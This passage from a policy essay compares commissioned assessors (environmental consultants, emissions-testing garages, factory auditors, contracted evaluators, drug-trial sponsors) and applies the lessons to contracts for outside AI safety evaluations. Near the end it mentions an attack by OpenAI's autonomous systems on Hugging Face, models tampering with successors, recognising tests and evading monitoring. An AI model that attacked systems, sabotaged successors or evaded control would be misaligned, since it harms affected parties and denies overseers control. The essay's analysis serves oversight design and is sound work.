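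The median report found two significant effects from the project itself and none from its combination with other projects nearby. The number of significant effects was low in every jurisdiction, although the projects and the number of possible effects varied greatly. One innocent explanation is that the prospect of an assessment deters the most harmful proposals. Singh and colleagues also identified several ways the assessment methods could make significant effects hard to find.

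Most of the predicted reduction in harm came from mitigation. In about 13 of the reports, the consultants judged the effects both before and after the proposed measures. They proposed remedies for 447 significant effects and judged that 425 of these would no longer be significant once the developer had applied the remedies, leaving 22. If the remedies failed for one in five of the 425, there would be 107 significant effects, nearly five times as many as the consultants predicted.

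Singh and colleagues found no report that assessed both how well its remedies would work and how uncertain that was. The consultants may still have been right about many of these remedies, since some problems are easy to fix. In the typical jurisdiction, between 5 and 11 per cent of the measures came with phrases such as "where feasible", which left it unclear whether the developer had to do anything.

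The reports on mines also covered too short a period. Rock that a mine exposes can make water acidic for decades or centuries after the mine closes. Of nine reports on mines with this risk, only one covered a period long enough to match the scientific evidence, and most stopped at closure or within the four years after it. All nine proposed measures to prevent or treat the acid, but these can fail without upkeep. The short horizon is like the ten-minute limit on the coding agent's tasks, because an accurate study of the first four years can miss most of the damage. It isn't clear whether the developers, the authorities or the consultants chose the horizon, so the finding doesn't show that clients caused the problem.

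Consultants also had plenty of discretion over the final verdict. Every report relied on professional judgement for most or all of its decisions about significance, and 69 per cent didn't clearly describe the criteria. A well-meaning consultant could lean toward the client without noticing, as in forensic psychology, where clients had more influence on scores that left more to the expert's judgement.

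AI companies use a version of the argument from mitigation when they find that a model has a dangerous ability but release it on the grounds that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. That conclusion depends more on the safeguards than on the test of the ability, but an assessor with ten paid days might spend nine testing the ability and one testing the safeguards.

### What consultants admit, and the comparison nobody has made

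Practitioners acknowledge some of these problems. EIANZ lists conscious and unconscious bias among the causes of inaccurate predictions, along with inexperience and poor data about conditions before the project. It also says reports tend to hide uncertainty, partly because practitioners want to appear confident and avoid challenge. Hiding uncertainty could suit a developer, but it could also suit a consultant who feared an argument with the authority or the public. EIANZ doesn't single out pressure from clients, and its short article can't replace asking consultants directly what their clients have requested.

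British Columbia's government had come to rely on professionals hired by industry for much of its environmental oversight, and in 2018 it reviewed the practice. Later that year it passed the Professional Governance Act, which put the bodies that license engineers, foresters, biologists and some other professions under a common overseer. Such supervision may deter misconduct, but it would do little about sincere but biased judgements that fall within accepted practice, and the company still chooses and pays the professional.

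The main gap in the EIA evidence is the lack of a comparison group. Nearly all the studies examine reports by consultants the developer hired or agencies responsible for the project, without matching reports by assessors someone else chose. Independent consultants might also write vaguely, trust unproven remedies and stop four years after a mine closes, out of professional habit. The audits can therefore show that the reports have faults, but not how many the contract causes.

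Audits of outcomes are also limited because they mostly cover projects that won approval. If an honest report leads the authority to refuse a harmful mine, nobody can check the report's predictions. The consultants with the most independent judgement may therefore be missing from the record. A fair test would give the same proposed project to two teams, one chosen by the developer and one by the authority, with the same budget and terms of reference. Comparing their reports could show whether findings depend on who chose the team, even if nobody built the project.

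### Garages that want the customer back

Vehicle inspections provide better evidence on repeat business. New York State licenses private garages to test cars for excessive pollution, and the driver chooses the garage. The driver wants the car to pass, and the garage wants to keep the driver's servicing and repair work, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. The garage bears almost none of the harm from the pollution if it passes a car it should have failed.

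*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 of these garages. Cars were more likely to pass where more garages competed for the same customers. Garages with more competitors were also more likely to lose a customer after failing their car, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

In the earlier formula for concealment, dV > pP, competition raises d, the amount by which honesty lowers the chance of keeping the business. Suppose a garage makes $1,000 a year in profit from a driver. In a town with one garage, failing the driver's car might raise the chance of losing the driver by 2 percentage points, so an honest result would cost the garage an expected $20 a year. In a town with six garages, the increase might be 20 points and the expected cost $200 a year, even if the test fee is the same.

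Areas with more garages might simply have cleaner cars, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of manipulation. New York tests cars built before 1996 by measuring their exhaust emissions. A mechanic can cheat by temporarily adjusting the car or testing a cleaner one in its place. Since 2004, the state has tested newer cars through their onboard computers, which makes the result harder to fake. Competition produced significantly more leniency where results were easiest to manipulate, a difference that cleaner cars alone wouldn't readily explain. Leniency also rose only with the number of nearby garages that could take a customer away.

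Each additional competitor had a smaller effect than the last, but the effect remained positive up to the sixth. New garages were more lenient under competition than established ones, probably because they had few customers and the price rules prevented them from attracting more with a discount. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition. These patterns all fit the prediction about repeat business and support the warning from models of credit ratings that more competition can make assessors less honest.

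Bennett and colleagues didn't retest the cars, so they inferred leniency from patterns in the pass rates and couldn't tell which individual results were false. No one assigned competitors to garages at random, either. But other studies, using data from California, Mexico and New York, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed.

The evidence from garages helps separate the effect of repeat business from that of a fixed price. Where the rules set the same fee for every garage, differences in fees can't explain why garages with more competitors pass more cars. The prospect of later repair work can explain it, even though no driver pays extra for a pass.

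AI assessors currently have few competitors, which should reduce the pressure on them to be lenient, but the White House accord may attract new ones. A new assessor with no reputation could win its first contracts by being lenient, as new garages seem to. Since nobody fixes the price of an AI audit, it could also charge less and do less work. A client looking for a cheap, reassuring report might then get one that was both confirmatory and superficial.

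### Factory auditors who return

In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows. Brands commonly rely on private auditors to check the factories they buy from, and either the brand or the factory may pay for the visit.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when the buyer did. One large company did all the audits, so the difference can't come from some auditing firms being stricter than others. But unlike in Gujarat, the payer was not assigned at random, so the factories that paid for their own audits may also have been better run.

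Audit teams also reported fewer violations when at least one member had been on the factory's previous audit team. Short and colleagues offer two explanations. Returning auditors may grow friendly with the managers and adopt their views, which would make the findings confirmatory. They may also recheck the problems they noticed last time and miss new ones, which would make the findings superficial even if the auditors had no wish to please. Paying auditors from a different budget would do little about the second problem, but sending new auditors could help with both.

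Teams with less experience or training also reported fewer violations, as did all-male teams. An untrained auditor may not know, for example, how to detect child labour when the children are absent on the day of the visit. The number of reported violations therefore can't show whether an auditor was biased or unskilled, or how many violations existed. Short and colleagues' data include only what auditors reported, and no second team checked for violations they missed.

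These patterns extend beyond factories. A review by Short and Toffel, summarised by Harvard Business School, also covers financial auditors and monitors of government programmes. It finds that outside monitors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the firm, are paid directly by it, face more competition or are less well trained. They also tend to be more lenient when they can sell the firm other services. An AI assessor that also offered advice on fixing safety problems would have this extra reason to keep its client happy.

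Rotating assessors in AI testing can lose useful knowledge, because a returning assessor already knows the company's tools and may remember weaknesses that a newcomer would take weeks to find. The factory study suggests that individuals can be rotated without giving up experience, since skilled auditors who were new to the factory had two advantages over a less experienced team that had been there before. An AI assessor could keep one person who knows the company's systems and give the final judgement to an experienced colleague who has never worked with that client. Some assessors may not yet have such a colleague, because the field has so few qualified people.

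## What contracted policy researchers report about pressure

Economists can tell from inspection records when assessors are lenient, but not what clients said to them. Other researchers have asked people who do contract work, mainly evaluators of government programmes, about this directly. The most useful survey covers a commission stage by stage, which helps to separate the influence of a client defining the question from the influence of a client commenting on a draft.

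### British academics and the ministries that hired them

An undergraduate class at the London School of Economics and its professor, Edward Page, ran that survey (LSE GV314 Group and Page 2014, *Evaluation under contract*). They collected 215 reports that the British government had commissioned since 2005 and looked up the academics who wrote them, then added academics whose university web pages mentioned similar work. They emailed 357 people, and 204 (57 per cent) replied. They left out commercial researchers, none of whom had answered their first approaches.

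| Stage | What the academics reported | Share of reports that supported the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of policy | 49% disagreed that government often risks commissioning research that might expose shortcomings; 31% agreed | Not measured |
| Design | The ministry had the precise questions in mind (45%), the researchers set them (27%), or both did (26%) | Ministry 50%; researchers 23%; both 57% |
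| Conduct | 17% had too much contact with officials; 73% had about the right amount | Too much contact 40%; right amount 48% |
| Writing up | 52% received requests for changes affecting the interpretation or weight of their findings | No request 46%; request and compromise 52%; all changes made 15% |

Ministry involvement made a clear difference only at the design stage. Of the 43 academics who set their own questions, 23 per cent wrote a report that supported the policy. Among the 124 whose ministry helped set the questions, 52 per cent did. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 such surveys. Some respondents described how ministries influenced the design. One ministry did not let a team compare the government's programme with a realistic control group. In another project, officials replaced the whole sample of case studies, which brought in more people who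 sympathised with the policy.

The theory of client-chosen tests predicts this pattern, but the survey can't prove that the questions caused it. Ministries may write precise questions for programmes that are running well and open questions for troubled ones. Academics who choose their own questions may also look for faults. Nobody knows how many of these policies deserved a supportive report, so the 23 per cent could be too low rather than the 50 per cent too high.

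The academics had far more to say about the writing-up stage. One official demanded figures he expected to flatter the programme, then wanted them removed when they didn't. The researcher refused, and the official's team kept emailing and phoning four or five times a day. The figures eventually disappeared from the executive summary, the part busy readers are most likely to see. Of the 89 academics who received requests for changes, 74 per cent reached a compromise, 20 per cent made every change and 5 per cent made none. Most of those who commented said they gave way on wording but not on substance.

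The LSE GV314 Group and Page concluded that academics mostly resisted pressure after the design stage, partly because reports were no more supportive when officials had requested changes. That inference is weak, because officials probably request more changes when a draft is critical. Suppose a ministry receives 100 drafts, half of them critical. It requests changes to the 50 critical ones, and 20 of them become supportive. Afterwards, 40 per cent of the reports it tried to change are supportive, compared with all of those it left alone. The requests would seem to have had no effect, or even to have backfired, although they reversed 20 conclusions. Only a comparison of each draft with its final version could show whether requests changed the conclusions. The 15 per cent in the table is also only two reports out of 13.

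The survey contains little about repeat business. If ministries learned to trust compliant researchers, they would presumably supervise experienced ones less. Among academics with more than five government contracts, 84 per cent did not complain of too much contact, compared with 71 per cent of the 21 first-timers. With so few first-timers, the difference could be due to chance.

Page credits two safeguards with limiting the damage. Academics who bend their findings for a client risk their standing among other academics, and ministries employ research managers who sometimes protect a study from their policy colleagues. AI companies may have a similar division between safety staff, who need to know what is wrong with a model, and the people preparing its launch, so it could matter a good deal which of them manages the assessor's contract. The academic safeguard may be harder to reproduce,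 because a lecturer who loses a ministry's goodwill still has a university post, while a small AI assessor may have little other work.

### Evaluators asked to misrepresent their findings

Surveys of professional evaluators ask about whole careers rather than a single report. For *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, Morris and Clark (2013) wrote to a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association, and 37 per cent replied. Of those who replied, 42 per cent said someone with a stake in an evaluation had pressed them to misrepresent findings, usually to make the results look better. In nearly 40 per cent of these episodes, the evaluators believed the person knew this was misrepresentation. They thought the pressure had succeeded in 16 per cent.

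The share of evaluators who have ever met pressure is a poor guide to how often it occurs in a single evaluation. Someone who has done 20 evaluations, each with a 3 per cent chance of pressure, has a 46 per cent chance of having met it at least once. Pressure also seems to be unevenly spread among evaluators. If they all faced this same risk, only about a quarter of those who had met pressure would have met it more than once, but in Morris and Clark's survey 70 per cent had. Some evaluators may have had longer careers or worse clients, and some may have a broader idea of what counts as pressure.

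*Don't tell me cause it hurts* (Pleger and Sager, 2016) found that around half of the evaluators in Switzerland who replied had experienced pressure, 90 per cent of them more than once. Pressure was more common in evaluations that judge whether a policy worked than in those meant to improve a policy still in progress. A safety test shortly before a model's release resembles the first kind, since the company needs a verdict and has little time left to change the model.

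Pleger, Sager and colleagues (2017), in *Are Some Countries More Prone to Pressure Evaluators than Others?*, compared surveys from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. In all four countries, the person who hired the evaluator was the main source of pressure. In *Prone to Pressure* (2016), a summary of the comparison for Social Science Space, Pleger and Sager report that clients' requests ranged from more positive wording to outright misinterpretation of results. The surveys used different questions, which may partly explain the differences between countries.

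The studies also disagree about how often evaluators give in to pressure. In contrast to the British and American results, Stockmann, Meyer and Schenke (2011) reported that attempts to influence German evaluators were usually subtle and often succeeded, particularly in some policy areas.

### The Dutch justice ministry's research centre

In the Netherlands, investigators could check researchers' complaints against documents. The Research and Documentation Centre (WODC) is part of the justice ministry but formally independent of it. Its own staff do about 30 per cent of its research, and it commissions the rest from outside researchers.

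In December 2017 the television programme Nieuwsuur reported that WODC researchers had reworded questions and changed unwelcome conclusions about soft-drugs policy at officials' request (DutchNews, *Justice ministry manipulated studies into cannabis policy, says Nieuwsuur*). A staff member had complained about this internally in 2014. In her letter, she wrote that the ministry had insisted that a study of regulated cannabis growing find the idea unfeasible (NL Times, *Dutch officials influence results of independent research*, 2017).

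The justice minister, Ferd Grapperhaus, set up three inquiries. One concluded that the employee had complained in good faith and on good grounds, and that several officials had handled her complaint badly. WODC's director resigned after that report, according to DutchNews' *Justice ministry research chief quits after report on whistleblower failings* (2018). In another inquiry, *Betrouwbaar onderzoek* (2018), Onderzoekscommissie WODC I went through the drafts, minutes and thousands of emails behind three drug studies. A motion before the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2019), cited this inquiry as evidence that some of the improper influence came from the ministry's leadership pressuring staff.

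The remaining inquiry, Onderzoekscommissie WODC II's *Ongemakkelijk onderzoek* ("uncomfortable research", 2019), covered WODC's work more generally. The committee reported that some officials repeatedly tried to influence studies, especially on politically sensitive subjects. Researchers usually resisted, but the committee thought it likely that, in at least a few studies, policy considerations had changed the question halfway through, changed the method or conclusion, or delayed publication. It found no sign that this had happened on a large scale.

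Formal rules had done little to prevent this pressure. Since 2016 a protocol had guaranteed WODC's freedom to publish and forbidden officials to order changes. According to *Policy research under pressure*, a later article on the case, officials got around the ban by suggesting "methodological" revisions or inviting junior researchers to meet a senior director. Fewer than a quarter of the WODC researchers who answered a survey had known the protocol's contents before the scandal broke. Each study also had a supervisory committee of outside experts, but officials could lobby before it first met and after it had finished. An AI assessor's contract that only prohibits direct orders would have the same weakness. Requiring a record of every comment the company makes on a draft would expose more of the pressure.

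In the same survey, 29 per cent of WODC's researchers and 23 per cent of its outside researchers reported unwanted influence from justice officials in the previous two years. WODC's researchers are civil servants who don't have to win another contract, yet they reported at least as much pressure as the outsiders. So clients may press just as hard when researchers have no hope of repeat business, though the researchers may be less willing to give in.

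WODC (2019) announced that, after the inquiries, the minister had decided to move it to a separate building, write its independence into a ministerial regulation, tighten the rules on policy research, and appoint people at both WODC and the ministry to enforce them. The committee wanted the ministry to have a say in what researchers study but not in how they study it. It objected to questions that officials had tailored to a desired answer, but a client can also narrow a question for legitimate reasons. In the British survey, the client's role in setting questions was the only form of involvement clearly associated with more supportive reports.

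### What the surveys miss

These surveys miss some of the researchers most exposed to pressure. The British survey excluded commercial firms, which probably depend more on repeat business than academics do. People who stopped taking contracts after a bad experience may also be hard to reach. Even a random sample leaves the true rate uncertain if most people don't reply. In Morris and Clark's survey, 42 per cent of respondents reported pressure, but the true rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from about 16 per cent, if none of the non-respondents had faced pressure, to nearly 79 per cent, if all of them had.

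Respondents also disagree about what pressure is. The Dutch questionnaire defined unwanted influence as pressure so strong that a researcher decides to change a study against their own conviction. Yet about 61 per cent of the WODC researchers who answered a question about giving in said that the attempts had failed because they refused to change anything, so those cases didn't meet the survey's definition. The British figures can mislead in a similar way. *Policy research under pressure* cites 17 per cent as the share of academics who experienced no pressure. That figure is the share who reported none of the survey's three main pressures, and the calculation counted any role for the ministry in developing the questions as pressure, although such a role is a normal part of buying research.

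Some requests also improve a report. A client may know that a table is out of date or that the assessor has misunderstood how a system works. *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019) argues that evaluators should be as open to criticism as anyone else, provided nobody asks them to distort their findings. *Betterment, undermining, support and distortion* (Pleger and Sager, 2018) proposes distinguishing helpful from harmful influence by asking whether the client knows it is exerting influence, whether it intends a result that would lower the quality of the work, and whether the change would violate scientific standards. The last question matters most, and an outsider can often answer it without guessing at anyone's motives.

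Clients might describe the same conversations differently, but few researchers have asked them. Pleger and Hadorn (2018), in *The big bad wolf's view*, surveyed Swiss clients and found that they were often unaware that evaluators felt under pressure. Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2022), in *Don't you forget about me*, tried to repeat the survey in the United States. They collected more than 55,000 email addresses but got only 62 usable responses. Clients who were dissatisfied with an evaluation reported more attempts at harmful influence, but the sample is too small to represent American clients in general.

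People may also be reluctant to admit that they gave in. In the Dutch survey, 3 per cent of WODC's researchers said they had changed results for policy reasons, while 9 per cent of outside researchers and nearly 10 per cent of supervisory committee members said they had seen WODC researchers do so. Embarrassment may explain the difference, but so may double counting, since several people can report seeing the same change.

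Questionnaires can't count accommodation that researchers don't notice in themselves. The advisers in the experiments on company valuations, who greatly underestimated their own bias, would presumably have reported little pressure. A researcher who anticipates a client's wishes may never receive a request. The LSE GV314 Group and Page quote an academic who wrote that years of depending on funders had produced a "docile" researcher who instinctively aimed to satisfy them. Few people recognise this in themselves, let alone publish it. Vaganay's comparison of reports with their results could detect this kind of spin because it didn't depend on anyone's memory or candour.

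AI assessors could leave better evidence of a client's influence by depositing their first draft with a third party before the client sees it. Anyone with access to the draft and the final report could then count the changes that made the model look safer. Over many reports, honest corrections should sometimes make a model look safer and sometimes less safe. The comparison would miss any softening before the first draft, so it would measure the client's influence on the text but not the assessor's own bias.

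### How tendering narrows the research

Procurement can also restrict research even when nobody presses for a particular answer. Cox and Barbrook-Johnson (2020), in *How does the commissioning process hinder the uptake of complexity-appropriate evaluation?*, interviewed nine people who commission policy evaluations and ten contractors who bid for them, mainly for one British government department. They asked why officials seldom buy evaluations that can change course as findings come in. Their study is the closest evidence on the effects of fixed scope itself.

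British government research procurement developed from systems for buying physical goods. A department lists the outputs it wants, bidders compete to supply them, and officials score each bid on quality and price. The rules normally prevent officials from discussing the methods with bidders beforehand. The signed contract ties the contractor to milestones and countable deliverables, with little room for changes.

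The people Cox and Barbrook-Johnson interviewed described several ways in which this favours familiar methods. Officials often had to spend the money within a single financial year, after a slow approval process had used up part of that year. The department usually kept its budget secret, so bidders couldn't tell whether a better but more expensive method would rule out their bid. Assessments of value for money often relied on the cost per unit of output, which rewards many survey responses over fewer careful interviews.

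The weight given to price can decide which testing method wins. Suppose an AI company invites bids to test a model. One assessor charges $100,000 for a standard set of 500 tasks, and the company's experts score the proposal 70 out of 100 for quality. Another charges $150,000 for the same tasks plus four weeks to follow up anything strange, and scores 90. The cheaper bid gets 100 points for price, and the other gets 67 because it costs one and a half times as much.

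| Weight given to price | Standard bid | Bid with follow-up time | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76 | 85 | Follow-up time |
| 30% | 79 | 83 | Follow-up time |
| 50% | 85 | 78 | Standard |

When price has a weight of 50 per cent, the company buys the test its own experts consider worse. An assessor who expects this won't offer the follow-up time, so the company may never learn that it was available. Several interviewees said that price weights above 30 or 50 per cent discouraged bidders from proposing anything unusual.

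Officials fear that a tender will fail or that they won't be able to defend an unfamiliar method, and contractors fear losing the bid. When the subject is complicated, the likely result is a superficial finding, even if nobody wants a reassuring one. A narrow method can also favour the client. The LSE GV314 Group and Page cite research on British health policy in which officials specified measures such as users' satisfaction and service providers' comments instead of a comparison with a control group. Such measures generally make a policy look better.

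Some interviewees acknowledged that tight specifications have advantages. They make bids easier to compare and suit simple questions and short deadlines. When officials invited creative proposals, they sometimes received bids too different to score fairly. This fits the theory from construction that fixed terms work well for routine jobs and badly for jobs likely to produce surprises.

Cox and Barbrook-Johnson's study shows how people on both sides think the rules affect their choices. It doesn't show how much better the research would be under other rules, because they didn't interview procurement officials or compare finished evaluations, and they found some participants through their own contacts. The suggested remedies are fairly modest. A department could publish a budget range, pay for a short planning stage after choosing the contractor, and set review points at which the two sides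 can move money between tasks.

Interviewees also said that clients and contractors who had worked together for years found it easier to deal with the unexpected, because they trusted each other. Procurement rules discourage such relationships, partly to avoid conflicts of interest. Repeat business can therefore make a fixed-scope contract less rigid, although it may also make an assessor reluctant to offend a client. A company that changed assessors for every model would have to replace that trust with written rights to extend or redirect the work.

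### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

A client can also accept a report without noticing that part of it is made up. In 2025, under a contract worth about A$440,000, the consultancy Deloitte reviewed the computer system that Australia's employment department uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. After the department published the report, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The department replaced the report with a corrected version, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI model. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, and the department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

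The case fits the prediction that fixed prices encourage shallow work, but it doesn't prove that the contract caused the errors. Staff paid by the hour can also trust a chatbot's references, and one case offers no comparison with Deloitte's work on other terms. The checking was superficial, but the errors didn't obviously help the department, and the findings weren't tilted in its favour. The report criticised the department's system for technical defects and for rules that officials couldn't clearly trace to the law.

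The department accepted the report it had ordered without catching the false references. Rudge could catch them because the report was public and he knew the subject, and Deloitte repaid money only after he did. If only a company and its assessor see an AI safety report, no outside reader can catch such errors, so an assessor that skipped the same checks would probably keep its whole fee.

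## What the contracts say in drug trials and AI evaluations

Clients and assessors rarely publish their contracts. Medical researchers have instead studied the protocols that ethics committees keep for the trials they approve, and questioned the offices at American medical schools that negotiate with sponsors. The best evidence on AI evaluation contracts comes from excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025, a survey of AI companies, and the terms that several assessors published in November 2026.

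### What drug sponsors may do with the results

*Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (Mello, Clarridge and Studdert, 2005) surveyed the negotiating offices of 122 American medical schools about which clauses they would accept, and 107 responded. More than 85 per cent of those said they would refuse a contract that let the sponsor revise the researchers' manuscript or decide whether to publish the results. They disagreed about less obvious forms of control.

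| Clause | Would allow | Would refuse | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor drafts the manuscript | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| Researchers may not share data with third parties after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |
| The sponsor adds its own statistical analyses to the manuscript | 24% | 47% | 29% |

A sponsor that writes the first draft and keeps the data from other scientists has considerable influence over what readers learn, even if it can't stop publication. The offices were also describing their own standards, and may have signed worse terms when a sponsor insisted. Disputes also arose after contracts were signed. In the previous year, 75 per cent of the offices had been in a dispute with a sponsor over payment, 30 per cent over intellectual property and 17 per cent over control of the data or access to it.

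The trials' own protocols gave sponsors more power than these standards would suggest. *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined 44 protocols that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 16 of the trials the sponsor could see the data as they accumulated, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. A sponsor that can do both can stop the trial while its drug happens to be ahead. If it looks at the results five times and stops at the first statistically significant lead, a useless drug has about a 7 per cent chance of appearing to work, compared with 2.5 per cent if it looks only at the end.

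Forty of the 44 protocols restricted the researchers' right to publish. In half of them, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the resulting articles mentioned the restrictions, so doctors reading them had no way of knowing that the sponsor could have blocked publication. Protocols from 2004 contained similar restrictions.

The largest of the three studies, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), examined 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement, approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 included an agreement about publication. The company could review or reject manuscripts under 393 of those agreements, and only 39 had no constraints. The figure of 393 combines agreements that let the company block publication with those that only let it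 comment on a manuscript.

Kasenda and colleagues also compared protocols with the published articles. In 25 cases the authors' statements implied that they could publish freely, but 18 of those 25 protocols contained restrictions. Readers of commissioned research therefore can't rely on authors' descriptions of a contract unless someone else has seen it.

These studies count sponsors that could block publication, most of which may never have tried. The maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, did try. It paid Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare Synthroid with cheaper rivals, under a contract that prohibited publication without the company's written consent. By the end of 1990, Dong's team had found the products interchangeable. The company attacked the study's methods and threatened legal action, and Dong withdrew the article shortly before a journal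 was due to print it in January 1995. The article appeared in 1997, and in the meantime patients kept paying for the more expensive drug.

### OpenAI's contract excerpts

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside groups that test its models before release. Under the first excerpt, an assessor may use its findings for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial and does not reveal confidential information without advance permission. The assessor must also submit the text to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before publishing anything.

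The clause is broader than OpenAI's stated aim of protecting confidentiality and accuracy. It doesn't limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse, and it sets no deadline for an answer. OpenAI released only extracts of the agreements, so other parts may set such limits. As released, the clause closely resembles the one that Dong signed, and more than 85 per cent of the medical schools in Mello's survey said they would reject a clause of this kind.

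An AI company has a reason for prepublication review that most drug makers lack. A full account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could be dangerous to publish. But the company can have those details removed without being able to veto the conclusion that the model helped.

The second excerpt defines confidential information to include the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement, along with more predictable items such as OpenAI's finances, customers and technology. An assessor might therefore break the contract by telling readers that the company had removed a paragraph or had allowed only eight days for the test. Kasenda and colleagues found a similar problem in medicine, except that the medical authors may simply not have bothered to mention their restrictions.

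The definition of a "non-public model" covers any version that OpenAI hasn't released by the date the assessor wants to publish, and everything the assessor discovers by using such a version is confidential. Suppose an assessor tests three versions of a model: an early snapshot, a version that refuses no request, and the one that customers eventually get. Only the last becomes public at launch. Findings about the other two stay confidential, even though the version that refuses nothing is the best guide to what the model can do once somebody gets past its safeguards.

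The remaining excerpt uses different names for the parties, so it probably comes from a different kind of agreement. Its confidentiality duties, except those covering trade secrets, lapse two years after OpenAI discloses the information. By then, the company will often have replaced the model. The excerpt lets the assessor publish results from the public version of the model. It also permits disclosures that a law or a court requires, provided the assessor tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. An assessor that wanted to voluntarily warn a government about an alarming finding would need to look for permission elsewhere in the contract or in the law.

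OpenAI's promise that no payment depends on the results appears in the post that accompanied the excerpts, but not in the excerpts. There is no reason to think OpenAI breaks this promise, but an assessor could enforce a contract clause more easily than a statement in a post.

### What companies said about their testers in 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the external testing of eight companies' models in 2025, using published documents and the companies' survey answers. It found no external tests of the models it reviewed from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and testing of the other five companies' models varied widely.

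| Company and model | Longest continuous access before release | Deepest access | Publication by the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No figure | Pre-release snapshots | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | A version without safety training or filters | With approval for pre-release tests; freely for the assessor's own tests of the released model |
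| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | A preview version with safety filters off | The company's own experts wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | A version without safety training or filters | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No figure | A version without safety training or filters | Freely after release |

The columns for time and access show the best terms that any assessor received. If one organisation had three weeks with GPT-5 and eight others had three days each, OpenAI's entry would be three weeks. Surprisingly, xAI gave the longest access and Z.ai gave the freest publication terms. xAI didn't name its testers, so nobody can ask them about their access. Z.ai is a Chinese company whose tester, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, belongs to a government ministry, and a right to publish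 is worth less to a tester that has other reasons to be discreet.

Google DeepMind kept the most control over the findings. Its testers, whom it paid and didn't name, chose their own methods and gave the company their analyses and raw data. The company's experts then decided how severe each harm was and wrote the reports. In drug trials, the bias toward sponsors was stronger in the conclusions than in the results, so it matters who draws the conclusions. If a tester found 40 dangerous answers, for example, the company could rate them all as low severity and still report the number accurately.

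OpenAI and its assessors usually agreed on which excerpts from an assessor's report to use, and the assessor checked the company's summary for accuracy, but OpenAI had the final say over what went into the system card. Anthropic also wrote its own summary of its assessors' findings. The assessors first shared their initial findings so that Anthropic's staff could try to reproduce them and compare them with internal results. This catches honest mistakes, but it also lets the company dispute a finding before anyone else sees it, much as British ministries did with draft evaluations.

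Most of these arrangements protected the evaluators' methods. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai kept no record of the evaluators' prompts or the models' replies, Anthropic used similar settings, and OpenAI offered them on request where it could. Without this protection, a company could train its next model on the test questions, and a good score would mean little. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for AI companies also commit not to store or analyse test runs without the evaluators' permission, and to give evaluators adequate time, computing power and access to the model's workings. But a company can do without outside evaluators if it can't find suitable ones after a reasonable effort, or if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe.

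OpenAI gave its outside testers early versions of GPT-5 as well as the final candidates. It had done the same for o3, an earlier model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). But the outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model widely among its own staff, whereas xAI's outside tests finished before wide internal deployment. This difference became much more important in 2026, when models caused serious trouble before any customer could use them. In 2025 it may have seemed small, since most people worried about what a model would do to its customers.

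### The promise of employee-like access

In the summer of 2026, details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model couldn't have caught it. A misaligned model might also do its worst damage inside the company, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on company procedures that no test of the model alone can check, such as whether monitoring covers every copy of the model. Apollo also notes that models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them.

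METR had already tried a broader approach in the spring, when several companies gave it information about their internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Ten days later, OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the principles was that the company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay because publishing a flaw early helps attackers. The delay is harder to justify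 when the finding can't help an attacker, for example if an assessor finds that the company's monitoring misses a fifth of its models' activity.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls for the developer to state its safety claims and for evaluators to try to prove or disprove them, with the results made public. This gives the client a large role in choosing the question, but safety claims can be tested more clearly than in a loosely worded review. For example, a single clear counterexample would disprove a company's claim that its models have never tried to evade control during internal use. Apollo warned that embedded evaluations might "not amount to much" if the evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

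### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November 2026. The work differs so much across the four agreements that the shared label "embedded assessment" is a little misleading.

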